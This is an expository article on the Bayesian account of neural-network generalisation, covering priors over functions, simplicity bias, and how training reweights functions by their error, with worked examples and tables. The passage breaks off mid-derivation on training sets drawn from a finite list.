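# Neural-network training as Bayesian reweighting of a prior over functions

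## Networks as functions and training as conditioning on data

A neural network is a program controlled by many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. One account of this process uses Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities when data arrive. Random weights produce some input-output behaviours far more often than others, and those frequencies can serve as a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. On this account, training rules out the behaviours that contradict the examples and leaves the relative odds of the others roughly unchanged. The physicist Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford have developed this idea, beginning with *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018).

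The account explains why large networks can generalise even though they usually have many more weights than training examples. Statisticians distrust models with that much freedom because they can fit the examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which fail on new data. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, illustrates this with five data points. A polynomial with 50 coefficients overfits them, but a network with about 4,000 weights fitted a smooth curve through them on each of five runs. When extra, awkwardly placed points were added to the data, the network fitted a far more complicated curve through all of them, so it was capable of overfitting the original five.

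The same thing happens with images. In 2016 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones. As Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) recount in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, the networks still fitted every training label, with only a moderate increase in computing effort. A network that has memorised random labels can do no better than chance on new photographs. Since the networks can memorise, training on the correct labels could in principle end in memorisation too, but it usually doesn't.

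In classification, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The training set S contains m examples drawn independently from one source, called the data distribution. Training error is the fraction of S that the network mislabels, and large networks routinely reach zero. Generalisation error is the probability that the network mislabels a new example from the same distribution. Researchers can't measure this probability directly for photographs, so they estimate it on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

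### One function, many weight settings

The Bayesian account works with functions instead of weights. Here, a function is a complete set of labels for a fixed list of inputs, whatever weights produce it. For example, with two input bits and one output bit, there are four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. With the labels listed in that order, the string 0110 represents XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1. Each of the four inputs can have either of two labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

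A network with six weights in the narrow sense (multipliers) and three biases (numbers that it adds) can express 0110. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) uses a network of this size for the same task. One setting that works has two intermediate units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and outputs label 1 whenever h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is positive. The sum comes to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 on the four inputs, which gives 0110.

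Plenty of other settings do the same job:

- The final −0.5 can take any value between −1 and 0.
- Multiplying everything that feeds into h₁ by ten, and dividing the weight that leads out of it by ten, changes nothing at all in the output.
- The two units can swap places.
- All nine numbers can move at once, each by up to 0.05 in either direction, and the four labels stay put.

So the weights that express 0110 fill a solid region of the nine-dimensional weight space. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) call the set of all weights that express one function its neutral space. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can yield one phenotype.

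The prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights expresses the function f, or the share of random draws that land in f's region. We use this share rather than a count of weight settings because most functions that a network can express have infinitely many settings. The prior depends on the architecture. *Lecture Notes* (2023) explains that a network without intermediate units cannot express XOR with any choice of weights, because no straight line separates the inputs that need a 1 from those that need a 0. For such a network, the prior probability of XOR, P(0110), is exactly zero.

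### Counting the functions that fit

A system with seven input bits is small enough to study in full, but it allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. There are 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so each function is a string of 128 binary labels, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings. Suppose the training set contains 64 of the inputs with their correct labels. A function that fits must match those 64 labels but can assign any labels to the other 64 inputs. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions with zero training error, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and only one of them is correct on every input.

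On each unseen input, half of the functions that fit the training data output 1 and half output 0. Fewer than five in a trillion of these functions label at least 90 per cent of the unseen inputs correctly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) simulated a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit, and it performed at chance level, as the counting implies.

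Networks of the usual size can express these bad functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a network with n input bits and l hidden layers (layers of intermediate units) can express all 2^(2ⁿ) functions if each hidden layer has n + 2ⁿ⁻¹/l + 1 units. For seven bits and two hidden layers, the formula gives 40 units per layer, which is the network Valle Pérez and colleagues used in their experiments. It has about 2,000 weights, counting biases. After 64 examples, the network can still express all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit them, so limits on what it can express cannot explain why training avoids the bad ones.

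There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, too many to list a function's label for each. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a function by its labels on the training and test images alone. Two networks that agree on all those images count as the same function, even if they would label some other image differently.

In the seven-bit system, if inputs are drawn uniformly from all 128, the generalisation error ε(f) is the fraction of the 128 that f mislabels. A function that fits 64 training inputs and mislabels 16 of the other 64 has ε(f) = 12.5 per cent, but its error on unseen inputs is 25 per cent. Some learning curves in this literature plot ε(f), and others plot the error on unseen inputs.

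### Bayes' rule with exact labels

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function once the data are in:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

The left-hand side is the posterior. The likelihood P(S|f) measures how well f accounts for the training labels, and for networks that reach zero training error it takes a blunt form, the zero-one likelihood: 1 if f labels every example in S correctly, 0 if it makes even one mistake. The remaining term, P(S), is the marginal likelihood, the total prior probability of all functions that fit S without error. Putting the zero-one likelihood into the rule gives

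P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on the training data gives probability zero to every function that makes a training error. It divides the probability of every other function by the same number, so their relative probabilities do not change. If f was a thousand times as probable as g beforehand and both fit the data, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

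Suppose we draw random weights repeatedly until we get a network that makes no mistakes on the training set. This procedure produces each function with exactly the probability P(f|S). The marginal likelihood P(S) is the chance that a single draw succeeds, so the procedure needs 1/P(S) draws on average. If all functions of seven bits were equally probable, fitting 64 examples would take about 10¹⁹ draws. A prior that puts much of its weight on functions that fit the data reduces this number, so P(S) also measures how well a network's prior suits a task.

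A made-up example with four functions shows the arithmetic. The true function is 0110, the four inputs are equally likely, and random weights produce only the functions below, with the prior probabilities shown. The training set is a single example, input 01 with label 1.

| Function | Generalisation error | Prior | Fits the example? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 50% | 0.50 | No | 0 |
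| 0101 | 50% | 0.25 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 0111 | 25% | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 0110 | 0% | 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 |

The three functions that fit had a total prior probability of P(S) = 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.50. Dividing by P(S) doubles each function's probability and keeps their ratio at 5:3:2. The average generalisation error, weighted by each function's probability, falls from about 41 per cent to 32.5 per cent.

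The example did not raise the true function's probability relative to that of 0101, which is wrong on half the inputs but happened to get this one right. A second example, input 10 with label 1, would eliminate 0101 and leave 0111 and 0110 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A function with low error fits more of the training sets that might have come up, so its advantage appears only when we average over training sets, not when we compare functions that all fit the same one.

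The rule therefore does not itself favour functions that are simple or accurate on unseen inputs. The prior alone determines the ranking among functions that fit the training data. With a uniform prior, all 2⁶⁴ candidates in the seven-bit example would be equally probable, and predictions on unseen inputs would be guesses. If this picture is to explain why networks generalise, P(f) has to be extremely uneven and give more weight to the kinds of functions that describe real data.

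The zero-one likelihood also assumes that the training labels are correct. A single wrong label in S gives the true function a posterior of zero. Bayesian treatments of networks often allow for noise, as MacKay did in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* in the early 1990s. MacKay applied Bayes' rule to weights, not functions, and compared networks using the marginal likelihood, which he called the "evidence". Across a set of trained networks, the evidence tracked test error very well, though much less well when the prior on the weights suited the problem badly. MacKay noted that no theory yet connected the two.

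### Generalising at all, and generalising a little better

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions about why neural networks generalise. The first is why a model that could memorise anything does much better than chance on new data. The statistician Leo Breiman raised this question in 1995, when he asked why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit. The second is why, among networks that already generalise, one training recipe beats another.

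The choice of training method usually changes accuracy by only a few per cent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a penalty for errors on small batches of examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite experiments in which small batches improved accuracy by up to 5 per cent over large ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite comparisons in which plain gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, came within a few per cent of SGD. Differences of this size can decide which system is worth using, but they cannot explain why a working classifier does so much better than guessing, which gives 90 per cent error on ten equally common categories.

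The Bayesian picture addresses the larger effect by attributing most of the improvement over chance to the prior, which exists before training begins. It explains little about the effect of batch size. This focus is reasonable for the image classifiers and small Boolean systems behind these numbers, but the relative size of the two effects is an empirical finding about those systems and may not hold everywhere. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect that much of the progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias present at the start.

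The picture therefore rests on two claims. The first is mathematical. Given a prior over functions and a training set, conditioning removes the functions that make errors on the set and rescales the others, and from this one can calculate how much functions of each error level gain on average as m grows. This can be proved, though any approximations used along the way need checking. The second claim, that real training behaves approximately like this conditioning, needs experiments because it does not follow from Bayes' rule. SGD starts at one random point and moves the weights until the errors are gone, rather than drawing networks and discarding those that fail, so it could easily end at some functions far more often than their share of the prior would suggest. Mingard and colleagues therefore define a separate probability for the optimiser, the chance that SGD from a random start ends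 at f, and estimate it by training a network many thousands of times and counting how often each function appears. If these estimates disagreed badly with P(f|S), the mathematics would still be correct, but it would describe drawing random networks until one fits the data rather than how networks are actually trained.

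## The prior: which functions an untrained network expresses

The Bayesian picture works only if the prior is very uneven, so researchers have tried to measure it. Written as an integral over all possible weights, the prior of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for all the weights together, p(θ) for the distribution they come from, and N(θ) for the function that the network expresses with those weights. The term 1[N(θ) = f] equals 1 if that function is f and 0 if it isn't. The integral adds up the probability of all the weight settings that produce f.

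### Counting random draws

Researchers usually estimate this integral by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues made 10⁸ draws for their seven-bit network. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can resolve. Changing the distribution of the weights barely changed the overall curve.

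Sampling can't measure the probabilities of rare functions. A function with a prior probability of 10⁻⁹ has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 10⁸ draws, and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ will almost certainly never appear, so counting can't reliably distinguish the two. The probabilities of the 2¹²⁸ functions sum to 1, so their average is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and at least one function must be at or below that average. Sampling therefore covers only about the top eight of roughly 38 orders of magnitude.

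### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

A second method replaces the network with an idealised one whose layers are infinitely wide. In *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1994), Radford Neal showed that such a network with random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. This happens because the output is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each hidden unit, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Later work extended the result to deep and convolutional networks.

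The outputs for two different inputs are correlated, because the same random weights produce both. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance for each pair of inputs, and the architecture determines the kernel. If the network assigns label 1 to positive outputs and 0 to the rest, P(f) is the probability that the Gaussian outputs have the signs that f requires. For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the probability of equal labels is

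1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This comes to 1/2 when ρ = 0 and 2/3 when ρ = 0.5.

Moderate correlations between outputs make the prior over functions on many inputs extremely uneven. Suppose that the outputs for every pair of 128 inputs have correlation 0.5. We can then write each output as (zᵢ − z₀)/√2, where z₀ and the zᵢ are independent, identically distributed Gaussians. The number of inputs with label 1 is the number of zᵢ that exceed z₀. Since z₀ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 129 numbers, every count from 0 to 128 has probability 1/129. Only one function outputs 1 everywhere, so it has probability 1/129. About 2.4 × 10³⁷ functions output 1 on exactly 64 inputs, and the same probability is divided equally among them.

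Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation on ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew 10⁷ samples from a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and compared the frequency of each labelling with its frequency under the Gaussian process. The frequencies agreed very closely, but the comparison covered only labellings that appeared in both samples.

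For larger sets of inputs, no formula gives the probability of a pattern of signs, so a further approximation is necessary. On 1,000 inputs, two standard approximations gave logarithms of the probability that differed by less than about 10 per cent. The probabilities themselves can still be as far apart as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁰. These approximations can separate functions whose priors differ enormously, but they can't give an accurate prior for any one function.

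### Measuring complexity

The functions that random networks produce most often tend to have short descriptions. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's string of labels on a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of 128 zeros has a short program, but most strings of 128 labels have no program much shorter than the string itself. Switching to a different computer changes K(f) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on f.

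Theory gives us a reason to expect functions with short descriptions to be common. Suppose we feed a general-purpose computer random bits as its program. The shortest program for f has K(f) bits and comes up with probability 2^(−K(f)), so the computer prints f at least that often. Leonid Levin proved that the true probability is at most a constant factor higher.

A neural network isn't a general-purpose computer, so Levin's theorem does not apply to it directly. Related arguments for a wide class of input-output maps suggest an upper bound,

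P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The frequencies that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled fit this form. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest prior that a function can have. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

No algorithm can compute K(f) for every string, so tests of the bound need a substitute. The Oxford group mostly uses a measure that comes from the Lempel-Ziv compression method. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and adds a "word" to a dictionary whenever it reaches a stretch that the dictionary doesn't yet contain. Repetitive strings give few words. For a string of L labels, Mingard defines

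K_LZ = ½ log₂(L) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards).

With 128 labels the multiplier is 3.5, so a string that gives nine words over the two readings has a complexity of 31.5.

This measure detects repetition but misses other kinds of regularity. A short program can generate the digits of π, yet they would score as complex. The score also depends on the order in which we list the inputs. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so the bias is unlikely to be an artifact of this one.

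### Exact results for two simple networks

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* goes beyond sampling and proves a result about the perceptron, a network with no hidden units. The perceptron in the proof takes n input bits, has no bias term, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of the bits is positive. If the weight distribution is symmetric about zero, the number of input strings labelled 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

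The two-bit case is easy to check:

- If both weights are negative, the function is 0000.
- If both are positive, it is 0111.
- If the signs differ, the function has one or two 1s, depending on whether the negative or the positive weight is larger in size.

Each count from 0 to 3 has probability 1/4. But two functions have a count of one and two have a count of two, so each of those four has probability only 1/8. With more input bits, the number of functions sharing each count varies far more, and functions with very few or very many 1s are much more probable than typical ones. The same paper proves that adding layers of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, strengthens the effect.

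This proof covers only one kind of simplicity. A string with few 1s has a short description, because we can list where the 1s are. But many simple functions output equal numbers of 0s and 1s, such as the function that copies the first input bit.

Mingard analyses a network that connects the prior to a fuller notion of simplicity. Its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit tests one logical condition, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0". The output is 1 if any of the conditions holds, and an overall switch can reverse all the labels. Every setting of the network corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of "ands". The complexity of a function is the smallest number of variables in any such formula for it, counting repeats. XOR has complexity four because its shortest formula is "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)".

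With seven input bits and 64 hidden units, the prior is concentrated on functions that give nearly every input the same label. A random condition holds on a given input with probability 127/3⁷, or about 6 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 64 random conditions holds is about 98 per cent. Mingard proves that as the number of inputs grows, the two constant functions have almost all of the prior probability.

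Mingard also sampled the four-bit version of this network 10⁸ times. All but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions appeared. Functions with short formulas generally had far higher priors, but priors could differ widely among functions with formulas of the same length.

### Simple functions that networks rarely produce

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple function is probable. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, takes one sentence to describe. In Mingard's network with seven inputs and 64 hidden units, parity needs 64 different conditions that each mention all seven variables, so every hidden unit has to represent a different condition. Parity's prior probability is therefore 64!/3⁴⁴⁸, or about 10⁻¹²⁵, which is more than 80 orders of magnitude below the average probability of a function.

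Ordinary networks also rarely produce some simple functions. With five input bits, a function is a string of 32 labels. One simple string repeats 0011 eight times, which copies the fourth input bit. Another repeats 1001 eight times and outputs 1 when the fourth and fifth bits agree. This second function never appeared in Mingard's 10⁸ draws from a standard network. Its prior probability might still be above average, since the average for five bits is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it is much lower than its short description would suggest.

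The theory behind the bound implies that such exceptions, simple functions with low prior probability, take up little of the prior in total. They come from weight settings that are unusually simple, and most random weight settings aren't.

Different complexity measures also rank functions differently. If a function's list of labels repeats a block of five, the list compresses well and has low Lempel-Ziv complexity. But the function's shortest logical formula is long, because blocks of five don't line up with the input bits. Mingard concludes that no single ranking by complexity fits all learning systems. A low complexity score is therefore weak evidence that a particular network will often produce a particular function.

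### Why a preference for simple functions may not be enough

A network can favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. We therefore need the total prior at each level of complexity,

P(K) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f with complexity K.

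If the prior of a typical function falls as 2^(−aK), the total behaves as

P(K) ∼ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

With a = 1 the two effects cancel, and random draws give functions of every complexity about equally often. With a = 0.9, a function of complexity 20 is about 10²⁷ times as probable as one of complexity 120. But 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions have complexity 120, so a random draw is about a thousand times as likely to give a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20.

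Testing this requires a network whose bias researchers can adjust. ReLU networks are unsuitable because the spread of their random weights hardly affects the prior. If such a network has no bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number rescales the output but never changes its sign. Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh units, which squash their input into the range −1 to 1. Their network had seven input bits and ten layers of width 40. They drew 10⁸ sets of random weights at each of several values of σ_w, which sets the spread of the weights.

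At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, and the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, P(K) tilted strongly towards complex functions, although the simplest individual functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. After training, this network generalised much worse on simple tasks.

The figure of 10²⁵ is an estimate. It gives the simplest functions a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too low for them to show up in 10⁸ draws. To cover this range, Mingard divides P(K), the total probability at complexity K, by the number of functions at that complexity, which treats them all as equally probable. The exceptions above show that this can be badly wrong for a particular function. The tilt in P(K) is better supported because it comes directly from the complexities of the sampled functions.

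Mingard and colleagues found the same contrast between the two weight widths with four and five input bits, although Lempel-Ziv complexity is a cruder measure on such short strings. For images, they instead measured complexity by the fraction of images that have a differently labelled point nearby. On 1,000 MNIST images, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 greatly increased the prior probability of complex functions.

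Not every network that favours simple functions has a flat P(K). In Mingard's network of logical conditions, P(K) falls as complexity rises, whether complexity is measured by Lempel-Ziv or by formula length. That network favours simple functions so strongly that complex ones are rare even as a group.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

σ_w controls how the difference between two inputs changes as they pass through the layers. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, each layer makes the two signals more alike. In an infinitely deep ordered network, all inputs become perfectly correlated and receive the same label, so only the two constant functions remain.

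Large weights produce the chaotic regime. They push tanh units towards their extreme values, and two similar inputs can push the same unit to opposite extremes. As depth grows, the correlation between any two different inputs settles below 1. This limit approaches zero as σ_w increases with the size of the bias terms held fixed.

We can follow the process in an infinitely wide network. With very large weights, a tanh unit outputs just the sign of its input. If two signals enter a layer with correlation c, they leave it with correlation

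(2/π) arcsin(c).

A correlation of 0.5 drops to 0.33 after one layer, 0.22 after two and less than 0.01 after ten. In the limit the outputs are uncorrelated and, because they are Gaussian, independent. Each label is then a separate fair coin toss, so every function on 128 inputs has the same prior, 2⁻¹²⁸. The network has no simplicity bias left and is the uniform learner that performs at chance. The ten-layer network with σ_w = 8 still has a bias of 10²⁵, so it is well short of this limit.

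### Transformers and other architectures

Because the small Boolean networks could be a special case, Mingard's 2025 thesis samples the priors of several other kinds of model, including convolutional and residual networks for images, a network for graph data, and a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Each function assigned one of two labels to each of 20 or 100 inputs, and each experiment used 10⁸ draws.

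Apart from the few most probable functions, the priors all followed nearly the same curve, Zipf's law, in which P(f) is proportional to 1/rank and the most probable function has rank 1. We would expect this from a flat P(K). If about 2^K functions are simpler than f, then f has a rank of about 2^K, so a prior of 2^(−K) is about 1/rank.

With 20 inputs there are about a million functions, and the law held almost to the end of the list. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰, and sampling reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Mingard's evidence for the rest is indirect. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the rate of decline over the whole list fixes the height of the curve at the top. The measured height matched a decline of exactly 1/rank. A slightly steeper decline, 1/rank^1.1, would have made the top of the curve seven times as high.

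These results extend the evidence for an uneven prior well beyond Boolean functions. The evidence for transformers is still limited, because it covers only an untrained model's binary labels on at most 100 inputs, which are very different from the text a trained language model produces.

Some networks do not follow Zipf's law. Chaotic tanh networks have flatter curves, as do perceptrons with Boolean inputs, where the correlations between inputs are too weak. A network can also follow the law without its prior favouring useful functions. An idealised network in which all pairs of inputs have the same sufficiently high correlation does so, but its prior does not depend on which inputs resemble each other. The usefulness of a prior also depends on the order of the functions along the curve, which differed between fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

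## The training factor: which functions gain and which lose

On any one training set, training raises the probability of an inaccurate function that happens to fit by the same factor as that of a perfect one. To see the effect of accuracy, we average over training sets of m examples drawn from the data distribution. The training factor of a function f, written t(f,m), is the average number by which training multiplies the function's prior probability.

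### From survival to the factor

A function with generalisation error ε labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − ε. Since the m examples are independent, it labels all of them correctly with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

A function that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs fits 10 random examples about 60 per cent of the time and 100 random examples about 0.6 per cent of the time. This survival probability is the average of the zero-one likelihood P(S|f) over training sets. In the appendix to their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues mistakenly write the posterior P(f|S) on the left-hand side of the equation for this average. They correctly call the quantity the mean likelihood in the version published in 2025.

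When the error ε is small, (1 − ε)^m is close to e^(−mε). The exponential is larger by a factor of roughly 1 + mε²/2, so the approximation is accurate when mε² is much smaller than 1. With ε = 1 per cent and m = 100, the exponential is 0.368 and the exact value is 0.366. With ε = 50 per cent and m = 10, the exponential is about seven times too large.

Next we need the average of the marginal likelihood P(S), the total prior probability of the functions that fit S. Each function contributes its prior times its chance of surviving:

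Z(m) = sum over f of P(f)(1 − ε(f))^m.

Z(m) is the probability that a network with random weights fits a random training set of m examples. It is 1 when m = 0 and falls as m grows.

By Bayes' rule, the average posterior of f is P(f) times the average of P(S|f)/P(S). That average is hard to compute because both parts of the fraction depend on S. Mingard and colleagues replace it with the average of P(S|f) divided by the average of P(S), which is the annealed approximation. It gives

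t(f,m) = (1 − ε(f))^m / Z(m),

and the average posterior is then approximately t(f,m)P(f). They expect the approximation to be accurate when P(S) varies little between training sets. It can be rough for very small sets: in the earlier example with four functions, one training example multiplies the true function's probability by 2.17 on average, and the formula gives 1.70.

The formula is exact for a slightly different procedure. Suppose we draw random weights and a fresh training set together, and keep the network only if it fits. Among the networks we keep, function f appears with probability exactly t(f,m)P(f). Guess and check instead holds one training set fixed until some network fits.

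In this formula, the factor depends only on f's error, so functions with the same error have the same factor, even if their labels or priors differ. We can therefore add up their priors and treat them as a group. This idea is older than the Oxford work. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) showed that learning curves depend only on how generalisation ability is distributed over the networks before learning.

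### The effect of one more example

The average error after m examples is the mean of ε(f) under the reweighted distribution:

ε_G(m) = sum over f of P(f)(1 − ε(f))^m ε(f), divided by Z(m).

This quantity also determines how Z(m) shrinks. Going from m to m + 1 examples multiplies each term of Z(m) by another 1 − ε(f), so

Z(m+1) = sum over f of P(f)(1 − ε(f))^m (1 − ε(f)) = Z(m) − Z(m)ε_G(m).

Dividing by Z(m) gives

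Z(m+1)/Z(m) = 1 − ε_G(m).

The left-hand side is the chance that a network which has fitted m random examples also fits the next one, and that chance is 1 minus its average error. For the training factor it follows that

t(f,m+1)/t(f,m) = (1 − ε(f)) / (1 − ε_G(m)).

A function gains weight from the next example if its error is below the current average and loses weight if its error is above average. The same rule appears in population genetics, where a variant's share of the population is multiplied each generation by its fitness divided by the mean fitness.

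The average falls as m grows, because the better functions gain at the expense of the worse ones. The same algebra gives the size of each step:

ε_G(m) − ε_G(m+1) = V(m) / (1 − ε_G(m)),

where V(m) is the variance of the errors under the reweighted distribution. The average stops falling only when all the remaining probability sits at a single level of error. Until then each example makes it harder to be above average, and a function with a fixed error that isn't the lowest available will eventually start to lose.

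### Gains since the start of training

In their preprint's appendix, Mingard and colleagues write that functions with error below the same average, ε_G(m), are "exponentially enhanced" by the training factor, and that functions with error above it are exponentially suppressed. This is correct for the effect of the next example, but not for the total change since training began, which t(f,m) measures.

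For the total, we multiply the individual steps together. Since Z(0) = 1,

Z(m) = (1 − ε_G(0)) × (1 − ε_G(1)) × … × (1 − ε_G(m−1)).

A function breaks even over the whole of training when (1 − ε)^m equals Z(m), or when

ε = 1 − Z(m)^(1/m).

At the total-gain threshold, a function's accuracy 1 − ε equals the geometric mean of the average accuracies at all the earlier steps. Unless all functions have the same error, those averages were lower than the current one, so this threshold lies above ε_G(m). A function whose error is between the two thresholds has a higher probability than it started with, but each new example now lowers that probability.

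Their derivation splits t(f,m) into two parts:

(1 − ε_G(m))^m / Z(m), and (1 − (ε(f) − ε_G(m))/(1 − ε_G(m)))^m.

The second part exceeds 1 exactly when ε(f) is below ε_G(m), as the statement requires. But the first part also exceeds 1, so a function can gain probability even when its second part is below 1.

A simple, artificial prior that spreads probability evenly over errors from 0 to 1 shows how large the difference can be. For this prior, Z(m) = 1/(m+1) and ε_G(m) = 1/(m+2). The table compares a function with 2 per cent error and one with none.

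| Examples | Average error ε_G(m) | Total-gain threshold | Factor at 2% error | Factor at 0% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 21.3% | 9.0 | 11 |
| 48 | 2.0% | 7.8% | 18.6 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 4.5% | 13.4 | 101 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.9% | 0.7 | 301 |

The probability of the function with 2 per cent error peaks at 48 examples, when the average error has also fallen to 2 per cent. At 100 examples, the function's error is well above the average and its probability is already falling, but that probability is still about 13 times its prior and doesn't drop below the prior until 279 examples. A function whose error is exactly ε_G(100) has gained by a factor of 38 at 100 examples, although under the statement it would be the borderline case. Functions between the two thresholds hold about 36 per cent of the reweighted probability at that point.

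The factor of 13 is an average over very unequal outcomes. A function with 2 per cent error fits about 13 per cent of training sets with 100 examples. If P(S) is close to Z(100) for every such training set, the function's probability rises about 101-fold on the sets it fits and drops to zero on the rest.

The ratio between the factors of two functions changes exponentially with m, since it equals ((1 − ε(f))/(1 − ε(g)))^m, but a single function's factor need not change exponentially. In the table, the perfect function's factor is m + 1, which grows only linearly, because the average accuracy of the remaining functions rises as the bad ones disappear.

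The total-gain threshold is also an upper limit on the average error, since ε_G(m) always lies at or below it. This closely resembles a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee from statistical learning theory, that Mingard and colleagues use for a single training set:

average error ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, and the average is over functions drawn from the posterior. Dropping the term containing δ and replacing m − 1 with m reduces the right-hand side to 1 − P(S)^(1/m). With m = 100, P(S) = 1/101 and 95 per cent confidence, the full bound is about 12 per cent. This is loose, since the average error in the example is below 1 per cent.

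### A good approximation can win for a long time

An even spread of errors is unrealistic for networks that can express every labelling, because most labellings are wrong on about half the inputs. A second made-up prior therefore gives a total probability of 10⁻⁶ to perfect functions, 10⁻³ to functions with 5 per cent error, and the rest to functions with 50 per cent error. The middle three columns show each group's percentage share of the reweighted distribution.

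| Examples | Perfect | 5% error | 50% error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 38% | 62% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 14% | 86% | about 0 | 4.3% |
| 135 | 50% | 50% | about 0 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 97% | 3% | about 0 | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement over chance comes in the first 20 examples, and functions with zero error contribute almost nothing to it. Each example halves the probability that a function with chance-level accuracy still fits all the data. The group of functions with 5 per cent error starts with a thousandth of the prior weight of the chance-level group, but outweighs it after about 11 examples.

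The group of functions with 5 per cent error peaks at 24 examples, with 99.6 per cent of the probability. It declines very slowly at first because it still has almost all the probability, which keeps the average error close to 5 per cent. It falls below its prior probability of 0.1 per cent only at 270 examples.

To find when the perfect functions catch up, we set their prior p₀ equal to the surviving part of the other group's prior, p₁(1 − ε)^m. This gives

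m = ln(p₁/p₀) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

or roughly ln(p₁/p₀)/ε for small errors. Here the ratio of priors is 1,000 and the groups draw level near m = 135. If the approximate functions had 1 per cent error instead of 5, the perfect group would need about 690 examples to catch up. Low error in the approximation delays the perfect functions far more than a high prior does, since the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of the prior ratio.

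Simplicity bias can delay the point at which the true function overtakes a simpler one that is slightly wrong. Suppose that each extra bit of complexity halves a function's prior, and compare a true function with a single simpler function that has 5 per cent error. For each extra bit, the true function needs about 13.5 more training examples to match the simpler function's posterior, on average. With ten extra bits, its prior is 1,024 times lower and it needs about 135 examples. Real networks don't follow the halving rule exactly, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the delay.

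In this example, replacing (1 − ε)^m with the approximation e^(−mε) throughout gives the 5 per cent group a share of 8 per cent after 10 training examples, instead of 38 per cent. This is because the approximation greatly overstates how many functions with 50 per cent error survive, and those functions still account for most of Z(m) at that stage. They matter less after 20 or more training examples, but e^(−20 × 0.5) is still nearly 50 times 2⁻²⁰, so the exact expression is safer whenever many functions perform at chance.

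### Training sets drawn from a finite list

So far each example has been an independent draw, so the same input can turn up twice. The experiments on seven-bit functions instead choose m different inputs from a list of N = 128. Suppose that f is wrong on k = εN of them. It fits the training set if all m inputs come from the N − k that it labels correctly. Writing C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, we get the survival probability

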